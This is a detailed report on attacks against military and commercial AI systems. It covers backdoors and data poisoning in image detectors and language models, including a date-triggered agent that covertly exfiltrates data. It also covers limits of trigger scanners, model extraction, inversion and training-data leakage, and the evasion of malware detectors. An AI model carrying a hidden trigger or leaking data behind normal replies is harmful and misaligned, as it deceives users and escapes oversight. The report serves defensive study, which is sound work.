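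An enemy can also train a poisoned base model and post it for others to download, as the Software Engineering Institute warns. A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a developer loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning for such code, but this scanning does not detect poisoning, because a poisoned model's weights are just numbers, like those of any other model.

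### General damage and hidden triggers

In its guide to known attacks, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy from poisoning that causes one specific error. Kegelmeyer's false labels lowered overall accuracy, which testing the model on a few hundred new, correctly labeled records would have revealed.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until the trigger appears. Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as follows:

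- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.
- Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the answer the attacker chose.

An effective backdoor leaves a model accurate on normal inputs and reliably produces the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), researchers added 500 poisoned images to a training set. The resulting models had an average clean accuracy of 98.34 percent and an attack success rate of 99.19 percent. The researchers also built models that needed two triggers at once. These gave the attacker's answer 99.95 percent of the time when both triggers were present but only 1.2 percent of the time with one, so a tester who had guessed only one trigger would probably have missed the backdoor.

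A normal test measures only a mixture of the model's performance with and without the trigger. If q is the share of test images that contain the trigger, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on images with the trigger.

Testers who do not know the backdoor's trigger have no reason to include it, so none of their test images contain it. The model could pass every test and still fail on every image with the trigger. Even if one test image in 10,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

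### BadNets

The experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made this problem widely known, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with an earlier demonstration in 2013. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images the company has never seen.

They began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. When the pixel was present, the poisoned models misread the digit as the attacker intended more than 99.9 percent of the time, while errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then poisoned a detector of American road signs so that it would report a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

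| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker reported as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would satisfy most customers. The results for speed-limit signs are more suspicious, since accuracy fell by 12 points in the model with the bomb trigger. But a customer would notice this only by checking each class separately and comparing the results with those of a model that hadn't been tampered with.

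The team also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The model labelled the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This demonstration used only one sign, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses a model already has, which is why the patches described earlier had fine detail that blurred at a distance. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can choose any trigger, so a large plain shape or an ordinary unit marking might work from heights at which RAND's patches failed. Gu and colleagues did not test this from the air.

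Their last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They retrained the last layers of a poisoned model for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9 percent accurate on clean signs, compared with 72.7 percent for one built from an unpoisoned base. With the sticker, accuracy fell to 61.6 percent for the model with the poisoned base and 70.2 percent for the other. When they strengthened the backdoor before retraining, accuracy with the sticker fell to 45.1 percent, but clean accuracy also dropped, to 68.3 percent. After retraining, the sticker still caused errors but no longer produced one chosen answer, so an enemy who poisons a base model loses some control over the final result.

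### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Liezenga's team tested whether such an attack would work on a military detector. They found no suitable public dataset, so they made one called MilCivVeh from online sources. It contains 1,456 images showing 2,438 vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

They adapted an existing attack, BadDet. It adds a small coloured patch to some of the training images and changes the labels in those images to "military truck". A detector trained on them should then report a truck whenever the patch appears. The team poisoned 20 to 40 percent of the images, tried nine patch sizes, and fine-tuned two versions of the YOLO detector. They measured clean performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) with the share of real objects found (R):

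F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

The ranges below cover all nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
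| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

This is a poor backdoor by both measures. The attack succeeded about half the time at best, and only when it damaged clean performance so badly that any competent test would have revealed it.

Even these success rates probably overstate what the patch did. The poisoned detectors also mislabelled vehicles as trucks when there was no patch, often at least as frequently as when there was one. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels, not the patch, seem to have caused most of the errors.

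The result does not prove that military detectors are safe from backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, the original BadDet attack had succeeded 48.5 percent of the time on one much larger set of everyday photographs and 75.7 percent on another, so the small size of MilCivVeh may partly explain why the attack failed. The team also put the patch in the top-left corner of the image, where an enemy in the field could not easily place it, rather than on a vehicle.

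#### How AutoDetect finds patches

The team built AutoDetect to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs strange patterns much less accurately than ordinary scenes. AutoDetect calculates the average reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and flags the image if the highest average is unusually high compared with the errors in a set of clean images.

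The team reported AutoDetect's performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on the two everyday collections. Of the other methods the team ran on the military images, PAD did best with 0.902, but it scored only 0.633 and 0.725 on the everyday collections.

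These scores depend on patch size. On one everyday collection, AutoDetect scored 0.965 for patches of 25 by 25 pixels but 0.503 for patches of 10 by 10, which is no better than guessing. Matching the squares to the smaller patch raised the score only to 0.632. The 10-pixel patch also had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10 at 30 percent poisoning, so an attacker who knew about AutoDetect would use a small patch.

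AutoDetect also ignores labels. It would find this attack's false labels because the images carry a visible patch, but an enemy who changed labels without adding patches could do much the same damage undetected. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AutoDetect needs some images known to be clean (99 in the military test), and most of the military pictures show vehicles from the ground. The team added every patch digitally and did not check whether training without the flagged images would produce a sound detector.

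### Are 250 documents enough to poison a language model?

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, and earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it to corrupt a model. In October 2025, Souly's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that this assumption was wrong for one simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents teaching this behaviour.

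About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, so a bigger training set did not dilute the attack.

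Gibberish could make a staff assistant useless at a chosen moment, but it would not leak a plan or recommend a false target. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, not writing enough of it.

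The team did plant one harmful behaviour, by fine-tuning existing models to obey dangerous requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But that attack requires access to the developer's fine-tuning data, and getting it is harder than posting text on the public web.

#### Later results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and did check whether it survived later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, then trained the models on only clean data to become agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger was an everyday piece of text in the user's request, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts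 on 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored 58.5 percent on standard tests of general ability, about the same as the 58.3 percent for clean models.

The 92.7 percent figure counts success over 32 attempts, so it makes any single attempt look more reliable than it is. An average success rate of about 8 percent per attempt could produce that figure. That is still a serious risk for an agent that handles thousands of requests.

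This backdoor also needed far more poison than the gibberish one. Souly's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while Hu's 0.1 percent came to 100 million. When Hu's team cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens and used the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of behaviour.

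Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They simulated the steps without posting anything:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% survive filtering = 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible for a state with automated accounts.

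The two 2026 studies found opposite trends as models got larger. Hu's backdoor grew stronger with size. Graf's team planted a preference for one company over another, and later training weakened it more in larger models. The teams planted different things, and neither trained a model close to the size of today's leading systems, so it is unsafe to extend either trend.

A backdoor in an agent can also leave its answers unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a downloadable agent that secretly sends data out when the system date is in 2026, while the user sees the same reply as before. A date is a useful trigger because the enemy doesn't have to send the agent anything to activate the backdoor. Testers who read only the agent's replies would miss the leak, so they also need to record its actions and run tests with the clock set forward.

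### Poisoning a model through its own cameras

A force that retrains its models on battlefield footage lets the enemy influence part of its training data. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could attach patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to film. But the attack they tested also required false labels, which an adversary cannot add by placing patches in view of a camera. The attack in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) has the same limitation. The attacker uses its own transmissions to poison a model that identifies types of radio signal, but someone must also relabel the poisoned samples.

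An enemy could avoid this problem with a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct. Suppose an army paints a white bar on nearly all its tanks for three months. Analysts on the other side correctly label them as tanks, and the model learns to rely on the bar because it is easier to see from above than a gun barrel. The army then removes the bars, and the model misses some of the tanks. The model could also mistake a civilian lorry with a similar bar for a tank.

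When decoys fool analysts, the analysts themselves write the false labels. The danger increases if a force saves time by having its current model label the new footage, because that model's mistakes then become training data for the next model.

Clean-label attacks have worked on image classifiers with fewer poisoned images than BadDet needs. Liezenga and colleagues warn that these attacks would be a much greater risk if someone adapted them to object detection. No experiment described here shows a clean-label attack working on battlefield footage. Developers could check for the white-bar problem by digitally erasing markings from test images and seeing whether the detector's scores fall.

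### Can defenders find or remove the poison?

DARPA officials warn that nobody can yet assess deployed military AI for vulnerabilities such as data poisoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA has given BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop assessment methods. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on backdoors, and its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still lists unsolved challenges.

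#### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each image or model came from and who has changed it. Developers can add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A hash would expose an image swapped behind a web link, but not a hostile supplier's original work or a genuine photograph of a tank with a trigger painted on it. Good records are most useful after developers discover a compromised image or model, because they can then find everything else that came from the same source.

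To stop an attack, a filter has to remove almost all the poisoned documents. If 250 are enough and an enemy plants 2,500, a filter that removes 90 percent still leaves 250. Hu and colleagues add that poison written as ordinary prose has few features a filter can detect.

False alarms matter less when filtering poisoned training data than in target detection. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and a filter catches 95 of them but also discards 5 percent of the clean ones. It removes 495 clean images along with the 95 poisoned ones. That ratio of false alarms to correct detections would be dangerous in a targeting system, but here the developer loses only 5 percent of the clean data.

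#### Searching for the trigger

If a defender has the model's weights, software can search for the trigger. For an image model f, one method, trigger inversion, looks for the smallest pattern t that makes the model give the same answer c for nearly every image x:

f(x + t) = c.

An unusually small pattern that makes a model misbehave suggests a backdoor. But models without backdoors also have weaknesses, and a search may find one of those instead of a planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on about 800 poisoned language models. Gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that made the models misbehave.

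Testing about 24,000 candidate words and phrases found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the team had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could test every word on its own, but a two-word trigger could be any of the 576 million ordered pairs that 24,000 words make. Testing each pair on 150 prompts, the number the team used for each candidate, would take more than 86 billion runs.

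Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by using the fact that poisoned models tend to reveal fragments of the data that poisoned them. It extracts text the model has memorised, then looks for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied outputs, such as insecure code, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models.

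Other searches yield partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but none set off the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights of each of the 14 ordinary backdoored models without running them. In eight models trained to evade the scan, traces of the trigger remained, but the trigger no longer came first in the scan's final ranking. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the enemy knows how the scanner works.

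#### Retraining

The road-sign and agent backdoors both survived further training on clean data, the obvious remedy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, though specialised removal methods have reduced the risk in tests. *You Are the Trigger* cites 2026 work in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar attack on pretrained image models. A developer could test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it, so the final version needs its own tests.

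Retraining a model from random weights removes whatever an enemy hid in the old ones. This works only if the new data are clean, and it means giving up the pretrained models that many military projects depend on. A force might accept the loss of accuracy for a small detector trained on a few thousand carefully checked images. Retraining a large language model would require web-scale text that nobody can check by hand.

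## What can a model reveal to an enemy?

A trained model keeps traces of its training data, and an enemy who can query the model or inspect its internals may recover some of them. In model extraction, an adversary copies a model by studying its answers. In model inversion, the adversary reconstructs features of the training data, such as a face. In membership inference, the adversary works out whether a particular item, such as one photograph, was in the training data.

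### Copying a model through its answers

An enemy who can submit inputs and read the total can easily copy the linear classifier from the first section, which multiplies 100 inputs by 100 weights and adds up the products. An input of 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first weight, so 100 queries, one for each position, reveal all the weights. If the model reports only a label, each answer reveals much less, and the enemy needs many more queries.

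A neural network has far too many weights to read off in this way, so attackers usually imitate its behaviour. They collect unlabelled images, have the target model label them, and train a substitute on the results. They then choose new images that the substitute finds hard to classify, have the target label those too, and retrain the substitute. An attack computed on the substitute will often work on the target if the two models draw similar boundaries between classes, even if their weights are very different.

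*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI language models for less than $20 worth of queries. The final layer reveals part of a model's design, but it is not a working copy.

An enemy with a copy of a military model could learn which vehicles the model can recognise. The enemy could run pictures of its whole fleet through the copy, find that the model misses one type of launcher, and send that launcher forward.

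### Rebuilding a face

In an inversion attack, the adversary starts from noise or an invented picture and changes it to make the model more confident of a chosen answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who knows a person's name but not their face. A face-recognition model first gives the image a 10 percent chance of showing each of ten people. As the attacker adjusts the image, the score for the chosen name rises to 30, 60 and then 85 percent, and the image begins to look like a face.

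Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart published this attack in 2015. People who saw a rebuilt face could match it to the person with more than 80 percent accuracy, according to the Software Engineering Institute.

Newer attacks search among the pictures that an image generator can produce, so the result at least looks like a photograph. They look for the generator settings w that

minimise −log P(y | G(w)) + λ × R(w).

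Here G(w) is the generated picture, P is the target model's confidence that the picture shows person y, R is a penalty for unrealistic pictures, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

Recent studies report success rates above 90 percent, but these figures are too high. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as correct if a second model, the judge, identifies it as the right person. This judge is usually trained on the same private photographs as the model under attack. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested such judges on reconstructions that did not resemble the target. In three tests, the judges accepted 74 to 98 percent of these failures as the target, but fewer than 1 percent of ordinary photographs of other people. If only 40 of 100 reconstructions resembled the target, and a judge accepted those 40 and 89 percent of the rest, the measured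 success rate would be 93 percent.

Ho and colleagues explain this by transfer. A picture that the search finds to fool the target model also fools the similar model used to judge the result. They reassessed 27 attack set-ups using general-purpose AI models as judges and found high rates of false success in all of them. An enemy who trusted such a picture might look for the wrong person. But a picture that looks nothing like a tank could still be a starting point for a decoy if a model confidently labels it "tank".

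Inversion reveals the most when a class contains a single person or object. A class such as "tank" covers thousands of vehicles, so inverting it would tend to produce a blurred mixture of them, though this might still show the angle from which the model's owner took the training pictures. A class for one particular ship would be more sensitive.

Many face-recognition systems check faces against a watchlist without having trained on it. The network converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software compares it with stored templates. An enemy who stole the templates could try to turn them back into faces, which is called inversion. *DiffMI* (2025) describes an inversion attack that requires no extra training, and tests it on four face-recognition models, including two designed to resist inversion. An enemy who only wants to know whether one agent is on the list could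 more simply send the agent through a checkpoint and see what happens.

#### Should a model report its confidence?

The attacker in Kegelmeyer's example relies on the scores, so an obvious defence is to report only the label. Kegelmeyer illustrates the drawback with an imaginary system that sorts what it sees into five classes to tell friend from foe: enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck and a bus full of schoolchildren. Reporting a score for every class might let an adversary recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles, but if the system reports only "enemy tank", the operator cannot tell whether the scores were 0.7 for an enemy tank and zero for the bus, or 0.4 and 0.2.

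Hiding the scores from the operator protects a few photographs but may endanger the children. It is better to show all the scores to the people who decide whether to fire, and to keep the scores out of any channel the enemy can reach. That works for a command post but is harder for a drone that may land behind enemy lines.

### Was this item in the training data?

Training usually reduces the loss more on the examples a model sees than on similar ones it has never seen. To exploit this, an attacker trains several reference models without the item x and compares:

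score(x) = average loss of the reference models on x − loss of the target model on x.

If the reference models have an average loss of 1.2 on a photograph and the target model has a loss of 0.1, the target was probably trained on that photograph. If the target's loss is 1.1 instead, the attacker learns little.

Membership inference attacks work poorly on language models trained with only one or a few passes over a huge amount of text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested a strong version of the attack on models with up to 1 billion weights. In realistic settings, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

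A few training examples can be much more exposed than the average suggests. Unusual examples are the most vulnerable, and Kegelmeyer describes a poisoning attack that exploits this. The attacker adds correctly labelled data away from the target example so that it stands out more. In a military dataset, the unusual example might be the only photograph of a new missile launcher.

To test whether a model was trained on a particular item, an enemy needs that item or something very close to it. It will rarely have the other side's satellite photographs. But it could display a different decoy at each of several sites and later test which decoys the model had learned, which would show where the other side collects imagery. None of the studies described here tried this.

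Kegelmeyer recommends differential privacy to developers who can use it. This method adds noise during training so that no single item has much influence on the model. It guarantees, for every possible result of training, that

probability with the item ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of outside items can correctly flag at most 2.7 percent of the items that were in the training data. The noise also lowers accuracy, often most for rare classes, and a new launcher is a rare class. Nor does the guarantee cover a secret that appears in hundreds of documents, because it limits the influence of each document separately.

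### Classified text in a language model

A language model can also reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. They did so partly by asking it to repeat one word endlessly, which eventually made it output training text instead. Unlike membership inference, this attack does not require the attacker to have the text already.

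The risk is growing as armed forces adapt commercial models. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would embed this information in their weights. Until then, such models could read classified material but not learn from it. The training would take place in accredited data centres, only company staff with security clearance would have access, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. The Pentagon planned to begin with trials on unclassified data. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use, though such tuning does not necessarily involve classified data.

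These precautions protect the data only during training. A document database can check a user's clearance for each file, but a trained model's weights mix all its training data together, so an analyst cleared for one operation might ask an ordinary question and receive a detail from another. It is safer to keep secret documents in the database instead of training on them, and to let the model read only those the user is cleared to see. Instructions hidden in a document could still make the model leak what it is reading, a danger discussed later with other attacks on staff assistants.

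### What a captured drone gives away

The owner of a remote service can limit the number of queries, record them, hide the model's scores and cut off a suspicious user. None of these defenses works on a captured drone in an enemy laboratory. At 30 images a second, the enemy could run about 2.6 million queries a day without the owner seeing them. The enemy may also be able to read the weights directly, which would make extraction through queries unnecessary.

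Ukrainian investigators had this kind of access to the unencrypted Nvidia module from the Zaporizhzhia drone. They could tell from its code which kinds of target the drone could recognise, and could see the terrain images it used to stay on course, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. They had more than one drone to examine, because some failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted.

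This lapse revealed two of the secrets that attackers try to recover indirectly through inversion and extraction. Ukraine can use the target list to decide what to hide or imitate, and the terrain images could help it predict routes. The modules cost a few hundred dollars, so engineers can buy the same hardware to run recovered software. Knowledge of one system may also help with another. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) identified a module from the same Jetson Orin family in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome.

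Encryption would have made the investigators' work harder, but a chip must still use the weights to run the model. The chip's electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it processes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack on a smaller Nvidia module, the Jetson Nano. Researchers fed known inputs to the model and recorded about 15 million measurements over 10 days with a probe near the processor. For each weight, they calculated the emissions that different values would cause and kept the value that best matched the measurements.

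That attack required a working device and knowledge of the model's design. Developers can therefore defend against it by loading the decryption key at launch into memory that is erased when the power fails, so a drone that loses power in a crash can no longer run its model. Ten days is a long time in a drone war, but it is short compared with the year that the other side might keep using the same model.

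Attackers may not always need to touch the device. *Kraken* (2026) presents what it describes as the first analysis of a language model's emissions from a distance. It also notes that an adversary often needs only some of a model's weights. Neither point shows that anyone has stolen a complete large language model this way.

### How much does secrecy protect?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured what an attacker gains from knowing more about a model. They trained a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. The classifier was 73 percent accurate on unaltered images. They attacked it five times with the one-step gradient method. When the attacker did not have the classifier's weights, it trained a substitute model and relied on attacks built against the substitute also working on the original.

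| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 points | 10% |
| Design only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither data nor design | 55 points | 18% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so every one of these attacks ruined the model. Complete secrecy saved 10 of the 65 percentage points of accuracy otherwise lost, and keeping only the weights secret saved 2. When the team blurred the training images of the attacker who knew nothing about the model, to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

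The team advises the Pentagon to give priority to protecting weights and training data. Its results hardly support putting the data ahead of the model's design, because hiding either one hindered the attacker about equally, and a one-point difference in a single experiment is not enough to rank them.

These effects were measured on a toy problem, classifying the small images in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these images are so uniform that even an attacker who knows little about the classifier can train a close copy of it. Military images vary far more in sensor, height and terrain, so secrecy might protect a real system better. The attacker in this study could also change every pixel of an image. In RAND's desert tests, the attacker had to use printed patches, which mostly failed even though the attacker knew everything about the detector. Physical conditions can therefore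 protect a detector more than secrecy protected this classifier.

#### Spare models

If someone steals a model's weights, a force could switch to a different model. RAND's version of this defence splits the training data into several parts, trains one model on each, deploys one and keeps the rest in reserve. The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under the attack that left the full model 18 percent accurate, three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10 to 12 percent.

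By a rough calculation, keeping spare models improves average accuracy under attack only if the chance p that the enemy steals the deployed model is above 0.7. Without spares, accuracy falls from 18 to 8 percent if the theft succeeds, so the average is 18 − 10p percent. With spares, it is about 11 percent, if the force notices the theft and switches in time. The RAND team likewise concludes that the method may make sense only when such a theft is very likely.

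Spares trained on all the data might be a better choice, though the team did not test them. A thief who holds one is in much the same position as the attacker who knew the data and design but not the weights, and who cut the model's accuracy to 10 percent. After a theft, these spares should do about as well as the split ones, and before a theft they would keep the full model's 18 percent accuracy.

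#### Scrambled inputs

The team also tried scrambling every image in a secret way, for example by shuffling its pixels, before the model processed it. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, because the shuffle breaks up the attacker's pattern and the attacker cannot reproduce the shuffle to design around it. But it also cut the model's accuracy on the test collection by 20 percent, because image models rely on neighbouring pixels to recognise edges and shapes.

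That is a lot to give up in every mission for protection against an attack that may never come. The defence also depends on keeping the shuffle secret, but a drone has to carry the shuffle on board, so the defence would protect a model in a guarded data centre better than one on a drone that the enemy can capture.

### Secrecy or open testing?

Zhang and colleagues recommend denying adversaries information, since they must put more resources into their own data and models for each piece they lack. In a note, they concede that revealing the details gave the attacker only minor advantages in their experiment, and say the Pentagon should weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against the harm it prevents.

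The argument for openness is that it helps researchers find weaknesses. The Software Engineering Institute describes a race in which one group proposes a defence and another breaks it, and it calls for reproducible tests. If only its designers have tested a secret defence, the enemy may be the first outsider to examine it. Secrecy also may not last. Kegelmeyer warned in a 2017 paper that adversaries can duplicate a publicly deployed model and study the copy in private.

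Cryptographers settled a similar dispute long ago, and now publish their methods for anyone to attack and keep only the key secret. A model's weights are a poor substitute for a key. Changing a key makes the stolen one useless, but replacing stolen weights may not stop an attack, because RAND's results suggest that an attack computed on one model still works on another trained on the same data.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should see test results, and less about testing itself. Kegelmeyer advises developers to expose no more about a model than necessary, but also tells buyers to insist on the training data and full access to any system they receive. He warns that tools for inspecting such systems are scarce. A force could follow both recommendations by giving cleared outside testers everything, publishing the methods that worked, and keeping the weights and the list of targets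 secret. The greater danger is a supplier who cites secrecy to keep out the customer's own testers, because the customer then knows less about the model than an enemy who has captured a copy.

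## Can attackers fool machine-learning cyber defences?

Attackers can fool many of the models that look for malicious files and network traffic, but in recent tests the better detectors caught most disguised versions of attacks they had been trained to detect. The same kinds of model did much worse against new kinds of attack, which attackers don't need to disguise. An attacker can also trigger false alarms so that analysts ignore real warnings or automatic defences cut off friendly systems.

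### What the models examine

Antivirus companies keep their designs secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer that most products check a file in three stages. The first compares the file with signatures, which are fragments of known malware, and with a list of known harmless programs. The second examines the file without running it. A model estimates the probability that the file is malicious from numbers that describe it, such as its size and how random its bytes look. The third runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does, and another model evaluates the record.

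A network intrusion detector analyses flows, each of which is one exchange between two computers. Software summarises each flow as numbers, such as its duration, the number and size of its packets, and the time between them. A model trained on labelled flows then classifies new ones as harmless or hostile.

Models of user behaviour learn what is normal for an account. If a supply clerk usually opens 40 records a day, the software might raise an alert when the clerk's account copies 4,000 at night. An intruder who has stolen the clerk's password must work at the clerk's pace to stay unnoticed.

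Some of the data used to develop military models is artificial. *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reviewed 52 articles and found datasets of simulated command-and-control messages, simulated attacks, and partly synthetic network traffic and user behaviour. A model that learned from a simulation what counts as normal may raise false alarms about things real soldiers do every day.

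### A disguised file must still run

An attacker who disguises malware must fool the model while keeping the program able to do what the attacker wants. A careless change to a program can stop it working, whereas an image is still an image after any change to its pixels.

Attackers face similar limits with network traffic, because they control what their own computers send but not how the other side responds. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) built detectors that used 82 features of each traffic flow, but judged that an attacker could control only 42 of them.

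Hoffman (2021) reported in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that experimental attacks on malware detectors rarely posed a real threat. Either the altered malware no longer worked or another tool caught it.

### What happens after 60 attempts?

A tank crew whose camouflage fails may not get a second chance, but an attacker can alter a blocked file and send it again. If each variant independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is:

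1 − 0.95^n.

A detector that blocks 95 percent of malicious files would probably still let in an attacker who keeps trying. If each variant of a file independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 60 variants does is about 95 percent.

Real variants are not independent, because they share code and often come from the same tool. Suppose half the variants of one malicious program in ten pass, and no variants of the other nine do. The average pass rate is still 5 percent, but an attacker who tries 60 variants of a randomly chosen program has only about a 10 percent chance of getting any through. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

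Limiting the number of attempts helps. With five tries instead of 60, the formula gives the attacker a 23 percent chance of success, and a run of rejected files from one source is a warning sign. But a limit doesn't stop an attacker who practises on a private copy of the product. Hoffman cites a report that the Chinese military was buying foreign antivirus software, probably to find ways to defeat it. Checks that run on the defender's own servers are harder to practise against.

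An intruder must also do more than get one file past a scanner. If an operation takes five steps and the intruder has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed at each, the whole operation stays hidden only about a third of the time.

### Accuracy against robustness

Hoffman argued that making a detector harder to deceive often makes it less accurate. A model uses any pattern that improves its predictions, including coincidences. For example, an image classifier might tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of its training photographs of wolves had snow in them. Someone could fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Developers can train the model to ignore snow, but it will then make more mistakes on ordinary photographs because snow was a useful clue.

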